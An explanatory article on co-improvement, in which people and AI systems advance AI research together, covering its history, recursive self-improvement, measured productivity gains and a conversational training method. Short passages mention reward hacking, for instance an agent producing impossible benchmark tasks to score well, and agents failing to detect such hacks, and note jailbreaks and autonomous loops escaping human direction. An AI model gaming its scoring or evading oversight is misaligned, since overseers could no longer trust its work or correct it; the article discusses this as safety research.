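# Co-improving AI: how AI systems and the people and tools that build them raise each other's capabilities

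## What co-improvement means and where the idea comes from

Co-improvement is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in which people and AI systems do AI research together, so that each makes the other more capable. Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, of Meta's research laboratory FAIR, gave it this name in a December 2025 position paper, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They proposed it as an alternative to self-improvement, in which an AI system improves all or part of itself without people taking part in that step.

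A later project at Meta illustrates how one turn of the loop begins. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, wanted a test of whether AI systems can repair faults in the code that trains AI models, specifically faults that let the training run finish but make the resulting model worse, with no error message pointing to the cause. A person wrote a detailed specification for the test and chose the source material, largely records of past faults in public training software such as PyTorch. A research agent, an AI system that plans, codes and runs experiments over many steps, then built ten tasks, had several models attempt them, read the results and revised the tasks. After five rounds, the experimenters split the run into two branches. In one, a person reviewed the results and told the agent how to proceed, and in the other the agent continued unaided.

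Developers can use a test like this to find a weakness in the current model, then train the next model until it does better. If the new model finds silent faults more reliably, it is more useful to the researcher who plans the next experiment, and the process starts again with a better model.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the network's errors. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or solve problems.

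Reinforcement learning builds on this. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Some scores come from people's preferences between answers. In mathematics and programming, scores often come from a verifier, a program or model that checks whether the work is correct. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) attributes a number of the past year's gains, particularly in those two fields, to training with verifiable answers.

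Any scoring rule leaves room for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how the score is measured instead of doing the task. The Meta project was clearly open to this because its agent had to produce a test on which models score low, and the easiest way to do that is to set impossible tasks. Li and colleagues therefore had a model judge the test itself and check, among other things, that the tasks were correct and feasible.

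To find out what a model can do, developers run it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench, for example, a model gets a real codebase and a real bug report, and must fix the bug and pass the project's own tests. In *When AI builds itself*, an account of its own AI development, Claude's maker Anthropic reports that SWE-bench scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Once scores reach the maximum, a benchmark no longer separates good models from better ones. Partly for that reason, some groups also publish a capabilities index, a single scale that combines many benchmark scores.

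Much of the remaining work is running experiments. A full-size training run takes so much computing power that researchers cannot try every idea on one. They train small models first, compare the results, and scale up what looks promising. Often something breaks at the larger scale, and they have to fix it and try again.

AI R&D usually means the research and engineering that produce new AI models. Anthropic divides it into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (deciding what experiments to run and interpreting the results). Until 2023, its staff did all of this by hand. Then they began to copy short pieces of code from chatbots. Later, coding agents could write and edit whole files, and by 2026 agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. Such an agent consists of a model and a harness, the software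 around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

Anthropic judged that by mid-2026 Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but was still well behind them in choosing goals. Researchers often call this missing ability "research taste", meaning judgement about which problems, experiments and results deserve attention.

The usual measure of what AI adds is uplift, or how much more a person or organisation produces with AI than without it. Uplift on single tasks does not carry over in full to an organisation, because some part of the process may not speed up and so become a bottleneck. Anthropic ran into such a bottleneck when its agents began to produce code faster than people could review it.

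### Weston and Foerster's proposal

Weston and Foerster disagree with much of their field about what AI research should aim for. They describe self-improvement as an effort to remove people from the loop as quickly as possible. People build a first system, which then continues without them. In co-improvement, people also build the first system, but they keep working with it. The researchers help the AI gain new abilities, and the AI helps the researchers understand and do more. The proposal differs from arrangements in which a person only approves or corrects a machine's work, because the researchers also become more capable.

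Weston and Foerster want AI systems that can take part in the whole of research. People and AI would jointly choose problems, build benchmarks, devise methods, plan and run experiments, and analyse errors. They would also work together on safety methods, the values that developers want a model to have, computing infrastructure, practical applications and writing papers. In group work, an AI would help several people pool their views and structure a debate. Weston and Foerster contrast this with "AI scientist" systems, which automate research from the first idea to the finished paper. They aim for better research and do not count a larger number of papers as success.

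The two authors address the objection that AI companies already do this. They grant that AI helps researchers write code and text, and that general progress gives models some research skills as a by-product. But skills improve further when developers target them. Coding ability rose because developers put a lot of effort into it, and AI research involves much more than coding. Developers should therefore write benchmarks for research collaboration, then create training data and methods that raise the scores. Co-improvement is thus a claim about where to direct effort, and it could be wrong. If models trained to work alone also proved to be the best partners, there would be little reason to train for partnership separately.

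The argument that co-improvement is faster draws on the history of the field. Weston and Foerster list several leaps in which new data and a new method arrived together:

- ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and AlexNet, a neural network trained on it
- text from the web, and large versions of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models
- examples of instructions with good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback
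- reasoning problems with checkable answers, and reinforcement learning on them

Each of these took researchers much effort and many dead ends. AI that helps with the search should shorten it. Because people and AI are currently good at different things, Weston and Foerster expect them to find the next major advance sooner by working together. They add that autonomous self-improvement is not yet mature enough to find it.

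This is a good argument that researchers with AI will outpace researchers without it, but a weaker one that they will outpace AI working alone. The second claim depends on how long human and AI skills stay complementary, and Weston and Foerster expect AI to surpass humans in more and more respects. They report no experiment on the question, though Li and colleagues, including Weston, later found that detailed human direction improved an agent's work on building benchmarks.

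They argue that co-improvement is safer because people can intervene. An autonomous system may pursue a badly specified goal, such as a version of "solving AI" that ignores what people need. Researchers who take part in every step can see more of what is happening and change course. They can also use the AI for safety research, perhaps even to develop mathematical theory good enough to prove a system safe. On this view, some present harms occur because models are not capable enough. For example, jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its safety rules, work because the model does not recognise them as jailbreaks.

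All of this assumes that a researcher who is present can also follow what the AI is doing. So far, the AI itself can give only limited help with that. Li and colleagues found that current research agents could not adequately locate reward hacks.

Weston and Foerster want to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They expect successful co-improvement to end where self-improvement would, with a superintelligent system that can improve itself, but with people guiding each step along the way. They call the end state co-superintelligence, in which AI would raise human abilities beyond their present level instead of replacing people, and people would remain a necessary part of every kind of decision-making. The paper does not explain what would keep people necessary once the system could improve without them.

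### What a system can change about itself

The term "self-improvement" covers practices that change an AI system to very different degrees. Weston and Foerster sort them by which of five things they change: the weights, the training data, the objective (the measure that training optimizes), the architecture (the layout of the network) and the code as a whole.

| Kind of self-improvement | What changes | Example | Open problem |
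|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Weights | Pretraining | Heavy use of data and computing power |
| Training on the model's own output | Weights, data | Reinforcement learning with a verifier | Reward hacking |
| Setting its own tasks | Weights, data | A model that writes problems and then trains on them | Quality and variety of the tasks |
| Judging its own work | Weights, data, objective | Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by written principles | Reliability of the model's judgements |
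| Changing its own algorithm or architecture | Weights, objective, architecture, code | AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better programs | Safety and correctness of the changes |
| Recursive self-improvement | All five | The Gödel machine, a theoretical design | Putting the theory into practice |

The last category in their list covers rhetorical uses of the term in the media and industry, where it is often unclear what, if anything, changes.

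In the 2010s, a model's weights were mostly all that improved automatically, and people set everything else by hand. By late 2025, developers of frontier models routinely used AI-generated training data and AI judges. Weston and Foerster wrote that systems that rewrite their own architecture and code were still in their infancy. That description soon became outdated for code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Engineers directed and reviewed that work, however, so it is closer to co-improvement than to a system that modifies itself unaided.

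The example shows that the depth of a change is separate from the part people play in it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that maps 1,250 papers, treats the two as separate axes. The first is what the system improves: its behaviour in use, its policy through training, the evaluator that defines "better", or the research process itself. The second is whether a person works inside the loop, reviews a signal the system generates automatically, or is absent.

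### Licklider, Engelbart and Good

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a partnership of this kind in his 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He started from a record he had tried to keep of his working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time had gone on getting into a position to think, by looking for information, plotting graphs or converting figures. Once he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours making the data comparable and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

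Licklider acknowledged that observing one person, himself, gave him weak evidence, but it led him to propose a division of labour. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. An employee quoted by Anthropic in 2026 describes much the same arrangement, in which people have the ideas and models implement and test them.

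Licklider was willing to concede that machines alone would do the leading intellectual work in the distant future, and he argued for a partnership between people and computers in the "fairly long interim" before that. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider said the 15 might be 10 or 500. Weston and Foerster's argument also depends on an interim of unknown length.

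Licklider wrote about thinking better with the help of a computer. Douglas Engelbart, of the Stanford Research Institute, added the idea that better thinking in turn produces better computer systems. His 1962 report, the subject of the Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, laid out a research programme for making people more effective at complex problems. Engelbart recommended equipping computer programmers first, because his own group would have to do a lot of programming and a tool that helped programmers would help the group build the next tool.

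He came to call this strategy bootstrapping. Engelbart (1969), in *Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques*, a report for NASA, described it in operation. The researchers were their own test subjects and did as much of their daily work as possible on the experimental system, including writing and editing the report. One of their tools, COPE, was a system for writing and debugging programs. The group converted COPE into its own programming language and from then on used COPE to debug and extend COPE. Engelbart called the group's assignment "recursive" because it was to develop tools that would make the group better at carrying out the assignment.

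Every step of the recursion in Engelbart's laboratory involved people, and none required a machine that could think. It is harder to say how fast the recursion ran, because the 1962 plan put off elaborate measurement. Engelbart expected any real gain to be obvious to the group, and he advised a more scientific approach only if none was obvious after a year or so.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described how machines could improve without people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely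 than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. In a passage quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*, Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's argument begins at the point where a machine beats people at everything. It does not cover co-improvement, which happens earlier, while AI is better than people at some parts of research and worse at others. The argument also does not establish that the gains would keep accelerating. For that, they must compound, meaning that each gain makes the next one come faster, rather than there being a single increase in speed. Each new machine might be a better designer than the last and still take longer to design its successor, if improvements became harder to find.

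Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later developed Good's idea under the name recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that he used the term for changes that increase a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks.

### Three loops

The strictest version of recursive self-improvement is a single program that rewrites itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that this design requires complete self-knowledge. The design is also constrained by Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove.

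A feedback loop requires only that the product of one round make the next round go better, whatever mixture of people and machines does the work. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, read Good's idea similarly, as a process that can be spread over people, agents, evaluators and computers. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

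Companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" differently. Its core meaning is that AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. Some companies apply the term to any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others reserve it for a process that runs without people. A company using the broader definition can truthfully report recursive self-improvement before AI can improve models without people.

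It is clearer to separate three loops according to what the AI works with.

An AI model makes researchers more productive or better informed, and they use that advantage to build a better model. This loop is co-improvement in Weston and Foerster's sense if the researchers become more capable as well as more productive. The loop can run only as fast as people can absorb and check what the model produces.

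**AI and tools.** A model improves the things developers use to build models, such as training code, harnesses, training data and verifiers. People may do no more than set the target and accept the result. For example, Anthropic gives each new Claude release code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. A speed-up helps the next model only if it carries over to real training runs, and Anthropic warns against reading the test scores as real-world speed-ups.

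When **AI works alone**, it also chooses the goals, judges the results, and designs and trains its own successor. Anthropic stated in 2026 that it had not reached this point.

The loops differ in who or what decides that a change is an improvement. A researcher can bring in outside information and can decide that the target was wrong. An automated loop has to rely on its signal, which may be a verifier, a learned reward or a model acting as judge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* treats the reliability of that signal as decisive for every method it covers. Salvaggio compares a fully closed loop to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. He argues that agents with the same training tend to converge on the same tasks, and that without varied input from outside the result is noise. The comparison does not prove that AI alone must fail, since a system might find ways to vary its own input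 or test its ideas against the world. Success on tasks with an automatic check does not settle the matter either, because people have already decided what counts as better in those tasks.

All three loops can run in one company at the same time, and a single model can take part in all of them within a day. If that company's models start to improve faster, the rate alone is not enough to determine which loop is responsible, or how much of the gain came from more computing power and staff.

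## How much AI speeds up the people who build it

A model has to make researchers more productive before that gain can help them improve its successor. Estimates of the effect on productivity range from a slowdown to an eightfold increase. They differ partly because people measure different things: the amount of code written, the time a task takes, the value of what one person produces, and the progress of the whole organisation.

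METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, uses a small example to show how measures of AI speedup can differ. In an eight-hour day, an engineer completes four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging). Each task takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still splits the day evenly between the two, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

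With AI, the engineer produces twice as much code and the same number of documents. The original day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speed-up of 50%. METR values output as the square root of documents times pull requests, so increasing one while the other stays the same has diminishing returns. By that formula, the engineer's output is worth 41% more.

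METR's example covers only one engineer, but it can be extended to an organisation. If colleagues can review only five of each engineer's eight daily pull requests, the other three wait in a queue and the organisation gains only 12%. An engineer who noticed the queue could write just five pull requests in two and a half hours and spend the rest of the day on documents, which would bring the gain back up to 31%.

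| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written | 4 pull requests | 8 pull requests | 100% |
| Time for the original tasks | 8 hours | 6 hours | 33% |
| Time for the new tasks | 12 hours | 8 hours | 50% |
| Value of one engineer's output | 4 | 5.7 | 41% |
| Value that gets through review | 4 | 4.5 | 12% |

If people know how much AI helps with each task and plan their day accordingly, the gain in value lies between the two time measures. Timing the original tasks gives too low a figure because it leaves out the benefit of moving effort to work that AI has sped up, and timing the new tasks gives too high a figure because it includes hours that nobody would have spent without AI. The gap grows with the speed-up. If pull requests become five times as fast, METR's figures are 67% for the original tasks, 124% for value and 200% for the new tasks. METR uses the term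 "Cadillac task" for a job that people take on only because AI has made it so much quicker.

### Timing tasks with and without AI

The best-known measurement of how AI affects time per task dates from early 2025 and covers an older generation of tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and they completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. Before each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and a Claude model of the time.

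Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. They misjudged the effect of AI even though they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would be long and which short. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%.

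Screen recordings showed developers spending less time writing code and searching for information, and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They knew their projects very well, while the AI lacked much of the unwritten knowledge the work required. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for newer or less familiar code, or for later models.

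Becker and colleagues fixed each task before randomly deciding whether the developer could use AI on it, so developers could not appear faster by writing more code or splitting up the work. Developers took longer with AI, but measuring productivity by lines of code would have shown a gain, because they wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had forecast.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both include zero effect.

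METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the people who expected most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, and another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Working hours were also harder to measure, since developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

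METR nevertheless wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models appear to cause "material acceleration". The trial alone is too imprecise to establish that, but METR also based its view on conversations with the participants.

Researchers can also estimate time savings without asking anyone to give up AI. An analysis by Amy Deng in METR's *Notes* covers 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Epoch AI, a research group, had models estimate how long engineers' work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken without AI. Both methods give only an upper limit on the time saved. Epoch AI points out that engineers without AI would build less or build something different.

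### From lines of code to finished software

Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic considers 80% a conservative figure, because its system misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining code came from automatic generators. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code. Code is easier to count than time, but Claude's share of it does not measure speed, because an engineer who dictated every line to Claude would reach 100% and might be no faster than before.

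The amount of code per engineer is somewhat more informative. At Anthropic it was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It also says it does not reward staff for writing more lines, so they have little reason to inflate the count.

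Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says the work would not have happened without AI, so the fixes did not save the company four years of labour. They had some value to the company, but the estimate does not measure it.

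In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary programmers at a software company, using records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

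To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, with coworkers' output in the same month as a baseline. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with use. By April 2026 it was 1.46 times its earlier level. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start, and estimates of the average effect ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method. Developers do not appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

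The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests to review but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals would not reveal slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, and the study did not measure the value of the added code.

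The age of the code also mattered. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits the METR trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers on projects that were ten years old on average. The difference also suggests that an AI company would gain more from AI on a new experiment than on software it has relied on for years.

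In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether the extra code led to more released software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work unattended. Lines of code rose to 17.3 times their previous level, commits (saved batches of changes) to 2.8 times, pull requests to 2.5 times, the number of projects a developer worked on to 1.5 times, and releases to only 1.3 times.

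Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work that remains at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They also found that more new apps had appeared in four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. The data cannot show whether the apps were poor or needed more time to gain users.

Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because a single release can contain more improvements than before. The comparison with AI companies is loose too, because researchers write much of their code to run an experiment once and never release it. An experiment matters to them if it teaches them something that leads to a better model.

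### What researchers say about their own output

Since nobody can count useful research directly, companies ask their staff. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model then in use inside the company. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or exactly what the question meant. It also cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate the benefit of AI.

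METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. METR had expected such a gap, because people estimating speed tend to include tasks they do only because AI has made them quick. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff answer such questions with their current tasks in mind. The wording of the March poll should have discouraged this, but it is hard to know whether respondents followed it.

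Even the value estimates could be too high. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR reviewed the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The sample was also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

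METR has also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, which asked a different question. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded, mainly from the answers of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objected that the sample was small and that the lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%". The wording also encouraged employees to say that the model could not do the job, and Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied a higher risk.

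These flaws would tend to make a model look less capable, while the biases in a productivity poll probably make it look more useful. The March poll had far more respondents, so the objection about sample size is much weaker for it. METR also doubts more generally whether people can judge how AI affects their own work, and that doubt applies to both polls.

### What eight times the code implies

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, avoids self-reports by starting from Anthropic's code figure. He presents the result as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. His simplest model treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results:

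output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before they had AI. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time, which gives the square root of 8, or about 2.8. He says he is quite unsure about that share. If coding took a third of the time, the factor would be 2.

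Whether code can substitute for other work matters much less. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would spend the time they save on other work, and coding would fall to about 17% of their day. To produce eight times the code in that time, they would have to write it about 23 times as fast. If code is a good substitute, they would code almost all day, and a fourfold speed-up would be enough. Researcher output roughly triples in both cases. If AI speeds up routine code much more than code in which mistakes are costly, Kwa's estimate of the increase in output drops to a factor of between 2.3 and 2.7.

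The data are a weaker point in the calculation, which assumes that an average line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. One reason Kwa gives for doubting this is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. Using a rough figure from METR's 2025 trial, he estimates that correcting for this would lower the code multiple from 8 to 4.4, and researcher uplift to about 2. But code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 to 5.8 times the old level between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. AI was already writing most of the code by then, so its use of more lines cannot explain much of that rise.

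Researchers may also be writing a lot of code that barely helps their research, perhaps because working with agents is fun. The model assumes that they divide their time to make the most progress. METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt that assumption, since the developers in it kept choosing a tool that slowed them down. Kwa still thinks uplift from coding agents was probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. Any help AI gives with the rest of a researcher's work would add to that.

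### From faster researchers to faster progress

A company's researchers can work much faster while its AI development speeds up only a little. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, examines what a true fourfold speed-up would mean. Under its strict interpretation, AI would have to be as useful to Anthropic as if every technical employee worked without AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

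Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so AI R&D speeds up less than its staff do. Redwood Research estimates that the speedup in R&D equals the speedup in staff raised to the power of 0.55. Staff working 4 times as fast would therefore make R&D about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to R&D and the other third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. Overall progress would then be about 1.75 times as fast.

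The author's own guess was that Anthropic's staff worked only about 1.55 times as fast with AI. The same calculation can turn that guess, and Kwa's, into a rate of progress:

| Estimate of how much faster researchers work | AI R&D | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood Research) | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 times (Kwa) | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 times (median answer at Anthropic) | 2.15 times | 1.75 times |

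The exponent of 0.55 is a guess. Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range a fourfold speed-up of the staff would make overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

If the author believed the fourfold figure was true in the strict sense, they would expect AI to match people at AI R&D in about two and a half years instead of five. Their estimate would change mainly because current models would have to be more capable than they had thought, and less because of the faster progress itself. Redwood Research wanted Anthropic to publish the exact question and say how seriously it took the answers.

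Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Mythos Preview that uplift would have to be roughly ten times larger than what it observed before overall progress doubled. Taken literally, this means staff would have to produce about 40 times as much, whereas Redwood Research puts the threshold at about 5.3. Either Anthropic expects research to gain far less from faster staff than Redwood Research does, or the figure of 4 does not describe a general speed-up of the staff's work. Kwa thinks Anthropic's published view of its overall speed is probably compatible with his own estimate, because the two describe different quantities.

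The most relevant of these measures for the first half of the loop is the value of a researcher's output, because code and saved time contribute to the next model only if they lead to results that someone can check and use. The whole organisation's progress depends on how much of that value reaches the next model, and on computing power and staff numbers.

The value gain from AI may also grow as models improve. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI raised the value of their work 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, but they gave both estimates at once, so the earlier one relied on memory. METR wants to survey the same people repeatedly and to run similar surveys inside AI companies. It advises companies to ask about value, and to prioritize asking managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work. In October 2026, METR independently assessed how much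 AI was accelerating R&D at Anthropic.

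## Training AI systems to work with researchers

Researchers also make AI models more capable, mainly by training them to solve problems alone. Weston and Foerster want benchmarks and training data for collaboration as well. The most developed work so far covers the narrower skill of following a programmer's wishes as they emerge over a conversation.

### What ordinary training leaves out

Reinforcement learning for programming usually starts from a complete description of the task and ends with a verifier's score. Nobody answers questions, changes the requirements or points out a misunderstanding, so the model can get the highest score without having to find out what someone wants.

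*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The developers interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work in about half of all turns. Claude Code, the most common agent in the collection, stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. *PersonaForge* (2026), which combines similar data with logs from an internally deployed assistant, reports a median of 10 user messages per session.

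Models also do worse on a problem when its description arrives in pieces. Li and colleagues took problems from LiveCodeBench-Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, and built versions in which a simulated user reveals or changes the requirements over several messages, but kept the final tests the same. Qwen3.5-27B, an Alibaba model with 27 billion weights, solved 60.9% of the original problems but only 37.2% of the conversational versions.

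Reinforcement learning on about 12,000 fully described problems raised the larger model's conversational score only to 38.0%. The same training did help a smaller model with 4 billion weights, raising its conversational score from 23.0% to 36.7% while its score on the original problems hardly changed. Training on fully described problems can therefore improve performance in conversation, though it is unclear why it did so only in the smaller model.

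### How AutoInteract builds a practice conversation

AutoInteract, the training method that Li and colleagues propose, turns programming tasks with automatic tests into conversations. To capture how users behave, a language model first summarised each SWE-chat developer's sessions in a profile covering expertise, vagueness, wordiness, and how often the developer pushed back or changed the requirements. The model then expanded the resulting 189 profiles to 1,000 by varying details such as job and preferred tools while keeping the behaviour the same. One profile describes an expert who opens with a detailed request, then turns terse, and responds to a faulty solution by naming a case where it fails.

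AutoInteract also needs general instructions for playing a developer. To write them, the system gave a language model the first part of a real session, had it write the developer's next message, and compared that message with the real one. It then revised the instructions to reduce the differences. In the final version, the simulated developer accepts the agent's work about 55% of the time, corrects it about 30% of the time and reports a failure about 7% of the time. Most of its messages have fewer than 20 words.

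Next, a controller program pairs a profile with a task and plans what the simulated user will reveal and when. This user can see the solution and the tests, which keeps its requests accurate, but it must not reveal them. The model to be trained plays the assistant and sees only what a real assistant would see.

One of these plans is about a bug in TextFSM, a Python library that uses templates to extract data from text. The library crashes when it tries to store a list. In the first message, the simulated developer reports the crash, says where it happens and gives a simple way to reproduce it. The assistant is supposed to diagnose the problem and outline a fix without writing the full patch. If the assistant asks for evidence, the developer supplies the exact error output and adds that existing templates must keep working.

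The developer holds back an important requirement until the third message. Some list patterns label the parts of each match, for instance as a name and an age, and the library must store these matches with their labels instead of as plain text. The conversation ends after the developer asks for the complete fix.

During training, the model reads the whole conversation and writes the missing reply. The original task's tests then run on its patch. The reward is the share of previously failing tests that now pass, or zero if the patch breaks something that used to work. To earn the full reward on the TextFSM bug, the model has to stop the crash, handle the labels and leave existing templates alone, even though it learned of these requirements at different times.

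A conversation is of little use for training if the model always succeeds or always fails. Li and colleagues therefore had the model and a stronger one, Kimi-K2.6, attempt each conversation three times, and kept the conversation only if the model scored at most 40% and Kimi-K2.6 scored at least 70%. An evaluator also rejected conversations that were unrealistic, did not fit the user's profile or leaked the solution. The controller could then revise its plan up to five times.

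Li and colleagues describe three versions of one conversation. The first pointed to the code that needed changing, and the weaker model scored 67%. The second removed this hint but also left out an example file and the expected behaviour, so even Kimi-K2.6 scored only 67%. The third restored the file and the expected behaviour without revealing the solution, and the weaker model scored 25% while Kimi-K2.6 scored 100%. Similar revisions raised the share of usable conversations from 9% to 28% for self-contained problems, and from 27% to 51% for bugs in existing software.

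### What the training achieved

Li and colleagues tested the trained models on LiveCodeBench-Pro, on its conversational version, and on *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 109 tasks rebuilt from 11,260 recorded sessions with coding agents. In *SWE-Together*, a simulated user stays silent unless the agent's work calls for one of the original developer's interventions. An AI judge then scores the finished code against a weighted list of requirements, and Li and colleagues counted a run as correct if it scored at least 85%.

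| Model and training | Original problems | Conversational problems | Average of the two | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, no further training | 36.8% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 6.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 37.1% | 36.7% | 36.9% | 17.0% |
| AutoInteract | 42.8% | 43.2% | 43.0% | 20.6% |
| 27 billion weights, no further training | 60.9% | 37.2% | 49.1% | 34.9% |
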